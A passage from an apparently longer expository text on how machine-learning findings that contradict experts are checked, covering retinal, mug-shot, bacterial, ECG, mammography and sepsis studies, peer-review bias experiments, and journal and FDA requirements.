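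If someone confirms a large leak, the score no longer counts as evidence, and belief in the claim should return to roughly where it was before the study, but not fall much further. According to Princeton University's page, such a failure means that the evidence fell short or that the claim holds more narrowly than originally stated, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

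## Experiments and trials that put a machine's finding to use

Once data leakage has discredited a model's score, reanalyzing the same data seldom shows whether the claim was true. Finding out requires new data, collected in a way that would probably expose a false claim. Researchers have measured features that a model seemed to use, altered such features at random, compared a machine's hypothesis with laboratory experiments, and let doctors use a model for some patients but not others.

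### Sex in photographs of the retina

A neural network can tell a man's retina from a woman's, which eye doctors cannot do. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British research project that used a single model of camera, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, whose clinics used several models. The network's AUROC for sex was 0.97 on new patients from each source.

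This result deserved more trust from the start than the perfect score for autism. Men and women in these collections generally had their photographs taken at the same clinics with the same cameras, so the model is unlikely to have inferred sex from the equipment. The result also passed a modest external test. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, another model trained on UK Biobank correctly identified sex in 86.5% of new photographs from that project and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye clinic. Its accuracy at the clinic was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina used for sharp central vision. Diseased eyes therefore seem to explain most of the drop.

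None of this identified how men's and women's retinas differ. In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues looked for features that people could name and measure without the network (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). They trained a network on only about 3,300 photographs, and its AUROC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then studied saliency maps and images altered to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". They used these pictures only to generate ideas, and wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men's retinas have more blood vessel branches.

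The team measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, picked nine that differed between the sexes, and measured those nine again in another 400. Five of those differences replicated. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, with a minus sign where it was in the opposite direction.

| Feature | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
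| More branching points in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |
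| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, and two reversed slightly. This is normal when researchers select the strongest results from a small sample, because some were strong by chance. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would have more vessel branches than a randomly chosen woman about 78% of the time based on the first sample, but 58% based on the second. If the study had ended after the first 100 photographs, the paper would have reported four false leads and exaggerated the other five differences.

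Two of the five surviving features were only narrowly significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The tests counted each eye as a separate case, although the 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so the evidence for these two features is weaker than it looks. The photographs also came from a hospital that had supplied some of the training images, although from different patients.

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the difference. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people who had never studied retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

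AUROC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from such a pair, so the people's results can be compared with the networks'. People did about as well as the team's own network but far worse than Poplin's, which scored 0.97. Most of what the more accurate networks detect is still unidentified. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the specific features as elusive.

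The training included a presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. People could have picked up other cues from the practice, and without a comparison group that only practised, it is unclear how much the named features helped. The experiment still shows that people can learn to see some of the difference. Ophthalmologists' earlier failure to see it suggests that they hadn't been trained to, and is only weak evidence that the retina shows no visible difference.

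### Faces and judges' decisions

An American judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict these decisions from mug shots taken in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predicted detention risk 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied did not account for the network's success.

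The claim is about how judges behave, and the two economists reject the idea that a face reveals criminality. The claim was also fairly plausible beforehand, because earlier studies had found that judges' decisions vary with race, the weather and whether the judge's favourite football team has lost.

To find out what the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program generate artificial faces and alter each one until its predicted risk rose or fell, changing as little else as possible. They left the interpretation to paid online workers, because researchers can read their own ideas into such images. The workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk. With feedback, their accuracy rose to nearly 70%, and many said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked.

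A separate group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions. To find a second feature, the economists retrained the network on jailed and released defendants who matched on grooming and repeated the procedure. This time many workers described a fuller or heavier face.

Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced. The average detention rate was about 23%. Practitioners in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern. But the two features together account for only about 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions, so they do little to explain why a judge jailed a particular person.

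The study's best safeguard was a "lock-box" of 19,009 cases that Ludwig and Mullainathan did not touch until the journal had accepted the paper. They then repeated the main analyses on those cases, and the core findings were similar. Because nobody could adjust a model after seeing the lock-box results, this design removes a doubt that remains about the fingerprint study, whose researchers kept adding data through several rounds of review. Setting cases aside does little harm to the analysis when data are plentiful, and editors could ask for it. A lock-box like this one can't show whether the pattern extends beyond one county, because the sealed cases came from there too.

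Sealed data also can't show that grooming influences judges, because poor grooming might go along with something else the judge sees or hears in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran an experiment in which people played the judge. Each participant saw a criminal record and a face that a computer had randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy. Participants were more likely to jail people with less groomed or thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, a link between real defendants' grooming and their circumstances can't explain that result. However, the participants were not judges and nobody went to jail, and the economists say that proving an effect on real decisions is beyond their paper. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which discusses their method, likewise calls a generated hypothesis "only the beginning".

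### A hypothesis about bacteria and an unpublished answer

A laboratory experiment can test a proposed mechanism directly, but it may take years. Researchers at Imperial College London and Google avoided the wait by asking an AI system a question that unpublished experiments had already answered. The system, Google's AI co-scientist, uses language models to propose and review hypotheses.

Genetic elements called cf-PICIs spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, which need tails to inject the DNA. Biologists had found the same elements in different bacterial species and did not know how they got there. According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, José Penadés's team at Imperial had suspected that the elements take tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and experiments proved the team right. Each kind of tail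 lets an element enter a different host.

Before the team made this public, it asked the co-scientist the same question. The system returned five hypotheses, and its top-ranked one matched the team's answer. Penadés first suspected a leak and emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Both the experiments and the AI test appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2025. The paper on the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, explains that an AI's hypothesis can otherwise take decades to validate.

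Critics object that the system already had most of the answer. It had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's group on how these elements steal tails from viruses. When the paper came out, the group believed an element could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell. It later discovered that elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked a limit the experts had taken for granted.

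The reply is that the decisive result was not public. *ay ay ay ai*, a commentary on the test, also quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses made sense. Penadés said of one of them, "we never thought about it, and we are now working on ..."

The objection makes the result less impressive, because a short step from published work is easier than a new idea. But the system still made a useful contribution by dropping a mistaken assumption that experts held. Consensus is weakest when it rests on an inherited limit that nobody has tested, and a system that ignores such a limit will sometimes be right.

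The test gives little idea of how often the system is right, because it consisted of one question, written by people who knew the answer. A fair estimate would need many such questions and a count of the wrong answers. The system's own reviews are a poor guide to which answers are right. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) includes the system's abbreviated review of a different answer to the same question, which proposed that small membrane bubbles released by bacteria help to carry the elements. That review also listed several observations in the answer's favour. Only the experiments gave a reason to believe one mechanism over another, and their results would have been equally good evidence if no AI had been involved.

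### Warnings from electrocardiograms

The results so far concern whether a pattern or mechanism exists. A hospital also needs to know whether patients do better when doctors act on a model's output. Doctors can act on an accurate model and still not help patients, as at the hypothetical cancer centre that withdrew radiotherapy from the patients who would have benefited from it.

Lin and colleagues ran such a test in Taiwan (published in 2024). Their model used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. A review of trials, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, gives the main figures. Lin's team randomly assigned 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 doctors, to two groups. For one group, doctors received the model's report, with a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6%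 of the patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

That is about one death fewer for every 140 patients. If the two groups were the same size, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with the warnings (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). One would expect this if the warnings caused the benefit, since doctors received no warnings about the other patients.

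A second review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, reports that 0.2% of the high-risk patients in the warning group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of those in the other group. It is hard to believe that a message caused a twelvefold difference. The comparison covers one cause of death in one subgroup, so it probably is based on few deaths and exaggerates the effect. The review also notes that several of the researchers declared financial benefits from the system, which is a good reason for another group to repeat the trial.

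Randomisation makes it possible to separate the effect of care from differences between patients, which the pneumonia records did not allow. In Lin's trial, the patients in the two groups differed only by chance, and the warnings were the only planned difference in their care. The lower death rate is therefore evidence that using the model helped.

The trial didn't show why the system helped. It didn't identify which part of the ECG indicates danger, or show that the model had found a new sign of disease. Perhaps any message that sends a doctor back to a very sick patient would do some good. A hospital could reasonably adopt the system without knowing the mechanism, but a cardiologist could not cite the trial as proof of one. Trials can also refute a mechanism that seemed sound. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example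 of drugs that were meant to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased deaths from them.

A trial's choice of outcome also limits what it can prove. The second review describes another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, in which a model alerted doctors to a type of heart attack that shows on an ECG. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Faster treatment probably helps patients, but this result does not show that more of them survived. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, which reviews 11 prospective trials, warns that accurate diagnosis does not by itself produce better outcomes.

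### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether all women need the second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers.

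According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. If every examination had either one reading or two, nearly nine in ten had only one.

The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning that the researchers set a limit beforehand on how much worse the new method could be, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result was within the limit. It does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and it leaves open an increase of up to 18%.

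Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with the same specificity of 98.5%. This share is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply that screening with AI found about 338 cancers and was followed by about 82 interval cancers, compared with about 262 and 93 without AI. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening rather than the drop in interval cancers.

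Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and finding one raises the sensitivity without helping her. The extra detections are probably not all of this kind, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The trial did not show whether fewer women will die.

MASAI is good evidence against having two radiologists read every mammogram, at least in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one still read every examination. The AI both chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and helped them examine it, so the trial can't show which function mattered more and isn't direct evidence for adopting either one alone.

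### The Epic sepsis model after hospitals adopted it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model to warn doctors of it. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and other researchers published one in 2021 and reported an AUROC of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In that test, the model identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside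 evaluations.

One likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much use. This resembles the illegitimate inputs in the surveys of leakage, except that the information was available when the model ran. Including it made the model's predictions look more informative to doctors than they were.

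In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or related tests.

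Much of that success depends on the scoring method. The higher figures come from crediting the model if it flags a patient at any time before sepsis begins. When Wong and colleagues instead scored each prediction on whether it was right about the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis patients over the whole visit, a hospital would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

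The alert threshold also differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to flag scores of 14 or more out of 100, while the threshold was 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. The evaluation left out patients who had no blood count and developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

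A model already in use can also affect the outcomes used to evaluate it. The study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably not large. However, all four systems had previously used the old version's alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the rates would have been without alerts.

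An evaluation of this kind shows how accurate a model is where people use it, which a developer's own test cannot do. It does not show whether patients benefit, and Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths. A model's popularity with hospitals is poor evidence that it works. By August 2025, four years after the first critical evaluation, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

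## Studies of how reviewers treat findings that contradict them

Trials of a model need money and approval, so a contrary finding usually has to get past expert reviewers before anyone tests it on patients. One anecdote, like that of the reviewer who called the fingerprint result impossible, can't show how often experts reject true findings because of what they already believe. To study that, researchers have sent reviewers manuscripts that differ only in their results and followed rejected papers for years.

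### Identical methods, opposite results

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invented a study of whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Some psychologists thought it did, but behaviourists, who relied on rewards, firmly denied it. Mahoney sent the manuscript to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal and received 67 reviews. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. In one version the results supported the behaviourists, and in another Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the results contradicted them. Other reviewers received ambiguous results or none.

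The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake, since it described dividing eight children into groups of three. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 6.

| Results in the manuscript | Methods | Recommendation to publish | Reviewers who noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reviewers' school | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Contradicted it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
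| Ambiguous, with a favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ambiguous, with an unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 experiments on peer review, treats Mahoney's study as evidence that such bias is possible, not as a measure of its size. The groups were tiny, and the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement on the methods was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement, though they had predicted 0.69. A few harsh reviewers in one group could therefore have produced much of the gap between groups. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for instead of asking them.

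A larger experiment at two orthopaedics journals in 2008 and 2009 found a similar pattern among 210 reviewers. They recommended publishing an invented trial 97.3% of the time when its main result was positive and 80.0% of the time when the treatment made no difference. They also caught about half as many of the planted errors in the positive version as in the other.

Other studies have found smaller effects or no clear effect. The few earlier studies of this kind generally found larger effects than a preregistered conference experiment in 2020, according to *Discover*'s report on the experiment. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked 687 academics and 113 students to rate an abstract. The ratings were about the same whether the result confirmed the abstract's hypothesis or contradicted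 it. However, an abstract gives a reader little to criticise, and only about 6% of the academics invited took part. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found no significant difference in publication rates between real submissions with positive results and those with negative results (odds ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96).

Most of these experiments measured reviewers' preference for positive results, not their dislike of results that contradict their own views. Most contrary findings are positive results that experts did not expect, so the two biases have opposite effects on how reviewers judge them.

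*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to separating the response to null results from the response to surprising ones. The researchers showed 480 economists summaries of invented studies and varied whether the main effect was large or near zero, keeping the statistical precision the same. The economists thought a null result had a 14.1 percentage point lower chance of publication, and the gap grew by another 6.3 points if experts had forecast a large effect. But when experts had forecast no effect, a significant result kept its usual advantage over a null one. Most contrary findings are like this, reporting an effect where experts expected none, and the economists evidently didn't expect journals to penalize the surprise. However, they were guessing what journals would do, and a forecast by a few experts is much weaker than a field's settled belief.

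Strong disbelief in a hypothesis may reverse the preference for positive results. In *Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023), participants chose between experiments and rated their belief in the hypothesis from −2 to 2. Neutral participants preferred positive results by 0.37 points, and each one-step increase in belief added 0.29 to that preference. Based on those figures, someone at −2 would slightly prefer the negative result.

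### Scores for novel grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. They measured a proposal's novelty by how much it combined medical keywords that earlier papers had not combined.

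In one study, a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. This result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. On the 689 scores for which the team had full information about the proposals, the estimated effect of novelty was −2.67 on a 10-point scale after adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's format. Without these adjustments, it was −0.25, too small to distinguish from zero. The team argues that a missing factor is unlikely to explain the result, because adding more controls generally made the estimate more negative. However, it cannot rule out that very novel proposals really are less promising. The study also measured novelty by new combinations of keywords, which need not contradict what anyone believes.

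The random assignment gives firmer evidence about which evaluators are harsh. Those whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it roughly one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. The team did not detect a greater penalty for novelty among these close evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts see more of a proposal's faults. If so, an editor who sends a contrary finding only to the nearest specialists will get harsher reviews, but the same would happen with an ordinary finding.

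### Rejected papers that became highly cited

Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 of them, and other journals published 757 of the 946 they rejected. The 62 articles they accepted were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles.

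This is less damning than it sounds, because rejected manuscripts made up 92% of those that reached print. If the journals had chosen by lottery, all of the top 14 would have been rejects about a third of the time. The journals chose well on average, but there is no sign that they could spot the biggest successes. Editors turned down 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers, so reviewers' beliefs can't explain most of those rejections. The editors may have turned some down because a specialist journal would suit them better.

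Wider surveys also suggest that rejections and reviews help predict how often a paper will be cited. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts gained about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Only 3.8% gained more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals in which rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations than those with worse ones.

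All of this evidence relies on citation counts, which measure attention. People cite a paper because they believe it, but also because they use its method or want to attack it. The retracted cancer microbiome paper had 610 citations. Papers that are hard to replicate tend to receive more citations, as *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) also notes. A highly cited paper that reviewers rejected may therefore be a discovery they missed or an error they caught. Finding out which would require replicating the rejected papers.

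### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers to test them. Boudreau describes an experiment in which an emergency medicine journal sent its reviewers an invented trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied failed to mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones. Editors at the *BMJ* inserted eight errors into a paper they had accepted, and reviewers found about two on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no detectable difference.

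Those counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other eight. Only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting the migraine paper. At that rate, a majority of three independent reviewers would recommend acceptance less than 2% of the time. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones.

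Journals differ in how strictly they review papers, though. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper, with elementary flaws and an implausible claim about a cancer treatment, to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. A contrary finding may therefore have been published without surviving serious criticism.

Reviewers who see only the manuscript cannot find faulty code, and they can miss errors in the manuscript itself. In the study by Augusteijn and colleagues, about half of the participants saw a p-value that did not match the statistic printed beside it, and only three identified the error. Software can check for such mismatches in every paper with a short calculation.

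### When resistance is reasonable

A reviewer who doubts a contrary finding more than an expected one may just be applying Bayes' rule. In the illustrative calculation, where experts gave the claim a 5% chance of being true, about 88% of the high scores belonged to false claims. If experts had given it a 95% chance, only about 2% of the high scores would have belonged to false claims, even with the same methods. Reviewers therefore have good reason to search a contrary paper harder for mistakes, as Mahoney's reviewers may have done.

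This defence justifies suspecting a flaw that the manuscript does not reveal, but it does not justify giving the described methods a lower mark. In an experiment by Edzard Ernst, Karl Resch and John Garrow, reported in Times Higher Education, reviewers received one of two invented trials of an appetite suppressant. The trials were identical except that one tested an orthodox drug and the other tested homeopathic sulphur. A reviewer could sensibly believe the sulphur result less and ask to see the raw data, but would be wrong to call its design worse, because both trials had the same design.

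The defence also doesn't excuse the three-quarters of reviewers who missed the mistake in the paper they agreed with. If reviewers check only unwelcome results, errors that support the consensus go uncaught, and the consensus looks better supported than it is. Reviewers may not notice they are doing this. Augusteijn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers were more likely to reject a manuscript without significant results, but often believed they had rejected it for its design.

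The size of the problem is uncertain. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a 2019 lecture, warns that researchers have exaggerated the evidence for harmful cognitive biases and often study confirmation bias in artificial settings. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that reviewers sometimes judge the same work more harshly when they dislike the result, but it does not show how often they reject true findings.

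### Adding a different kind of reviewer

A retina specialist may not think to ask how the researchers split the data, and a machine-learning expert may not know that a virus infects shrimp. The closest evidence on panels that include both kinds of expert comes from journals that added a methods specialist to the usual reviewers. Boudreau reports that in a trial at a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician raised the reporting quality of 115 manuscripts by 5.5 points more than ordinary review did, from a starting average of 84.5. Giving reviewers a checklist had almost no effect.

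In a later trial, three *BMJ* journals randomly added a librarian to the reviewers of some literature reviews, to check how the authors had searched for studies. A literature review depends on that search much as a model depends on its data. After the first round of review, the rejection rate was 13.8 percentage points higher for manuscripts with a librarian reviewer. The revised papers were not detectably better reported, but the extra rejections may have removed the worst ones before anyone could compare them.

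Both trials added a reviewer instead of replacing one, so some of the effect may come from having more reviewers. Specialists were also hard to find, and editors sometimes had to invite eight or more librarians to get one. Still, a machine-learning reviewer seems worth the effort when a finding contradicts expert consensus, because the most likely faults are in the data handling.

An AI reviewer might fill part of that gap. Boudreau suggests that software could now detect many of the errors in the migraine paper, but that judging a new contribution is harder. AI reviewers caught flaws in the PRISM test, but that doesn't show they would treat contrary claims fairly. A model trained on the published literature could learn to favour the consensus, or could rate bold claims too highly. A journal can check for this with Mahoney's design by giving the same system two versions of a manuscript that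 are identical except that one reverses the results. The comparison is cleaner than with people because one system can review both versions without remembering the first.

### Judging the methods before the results

With a registered report, a journal makes its main decision before anyone knows the result. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain, researchers first submit their plan. If reviewers approve it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether or not the hypothesis is supported, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. Reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan. Results-blind review applies the same idea to finished studies by initially withholding the results from reviewers.

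Mahoney's table gives some direct support for reviewing papers without their results. Reviewers who saw no results recommended publication about as strongly as those who saw agreeable results, and much more strongly than those who saw contrary ones. Registered reports also lead to more published null results. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects that a null result is only an absence of evidence. The increase suggests that results have less influence on what gets published, but it doesn't suggest that the published findings are more often true.

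Researchers may also keep their boldest ideas for other outlets. The editors of *Experimental Economics*, who tried reviewing papers before the results were known, report often hearing the worry that authors with a revolutionary idea might prefer to see the result first and then aim for a more prestigious journal.

A larger difficulty in machine learning is that the result often already exists. Writing a plan after the team has seen the test score gives no protection, so the registered part has to be a new test, on data that the team has not yet collected or that someone else has withheld from them. Reviewers should also see the results eventually. The perfect score for autism and the shrimp virus in the cancer model were the best clues that something might be wrong, and a reviewer who saw only the methods would have missed both.

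### Appeals and tests agreed by opponents

Appeals let authors correct a bad review, but they also let persistent authors wear an editor down. The fingerprint team had added data before it won its appeal, while the brain-scan paper was accepted without the new participants the editor had asked for. A rule that appeals must include new data, or a new analysis that answers a specific objection, would have stopped the brain-scan paper without necessarily harming the fingerprint paper. Two cases cannot show how well the rule would work in general, and it would be unfair to authors whose reviewer had made an error of logic, since they should only need to point out the error.

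The rule also depends on reviewers naming an objection that data could answer. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents do this explicitly by agreeing on a test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it. By Bayes' rule, a pass counts for more when a sceptic helps design the test, because a false claim is then less likely to pass. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) asks whether a result should also carry extra weight when it comes from researchers who had opposed the theory it supports.

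*Many Labs 5* directly tested critics' explanation for a set of failed replications in psychology. The critics had blamed small samples and protocols that ignored expert advice. Researchers revised the protocols, had experts review them, and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories, typically with about 1,280 participants per original study. The two versions produced similar effect sizes, so expert review of the plans had made little difference to the results.

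Champod and Guo could use such an agreement to settle how much of the fingerprint finding was new. They would first decide how far the network must outperform a simple model that uses only pattern type for the result to count as a discovery. Then they would test both on prints from new people.

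## What journals, regulators and courts require

Champod and Guo are not obliged to agree on such a test, but some institutions can insist on evidence. A journal can refuse a paper, a regulator can disregard a model's output, and a judge can keep that output from the jury. Few of these institutions' written rules deal specifically with findings that contradict experts, but each rule can still be compared with the failures in earlier cases. Those failures included leaks in a study's plan, leaks in its code, and shortcuts shared by the training and test data.

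### Checklists and code policies at journals

The REFORMS checklist grew out of the surveys of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan organised a workshop on the problem in 2022, and most of the 19 researchers who agreed on the checklist had spoken at it or helped to run it. The 19 came from computer science, data science, mathematics, social science and biomedicine. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) intend the checklist for researchers designing studies, referees reviewing papers and journals enforcing standards.

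Some of its 32 items deal directly with leakage. Authors explain how they kept training and test data apart, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each input is legitimate. Honest answers would have exposed the EEG studies that split recordings between training and test data, but probably not the mistake in the autism gene model's code.

AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post by the checklist's makers, also describes errors of interpretation, such as calling a clinical model ready for use when nobody has tested it outside the original conditions. The makers concede that a checklist is "far from enough".

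Clinical prediction models have their own standards. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper should report. A paper can report a bad design completely, so a companion tool, PROBAST+AI (2025), helps readers judge the design. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One long-standing PROBAST question is whether every input would be available when doctors use the model. Reviewers who asked it would have caught the hospital studies that relied on diagnostic codes from after discharge. Reviewers using the tool should also have objected to the retinal study of autism, which took its two groups from different departments and years.

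There is little evidence that checklists change much on their own. In the Spanish journal trial, giving reviewers a checklist had almost no effect. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) ran a larger trial at *PLOS ONE* with 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. The journal asked half of the authors to complete a reporting checklist when they submitted. No assessed paper in either group fully complied with the guidelines. Full compliance is a strict standard, but the trial suggests that a checklist does little unless someone checks the answers. Neither trial measured whether checklists reduce leakage.

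The effectiveness of policies on sharing code and data also depends on enforcement. In 2011, *Science* began requiring authors to share both on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) asked for the materials behind 204 of its papers. They received materials for 44% and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%. The American Economic Association has a team check authors' data and code before its journals publish a paper.

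Rerunning code shows that it produces the published number, but someone also has to read the code, because a score inflated by data leakage is reproducible too. The faulty autism program would have given about 88% accuracy every time.

### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a framework for AI models that help to show whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes seven steps:

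1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define its context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will consider.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

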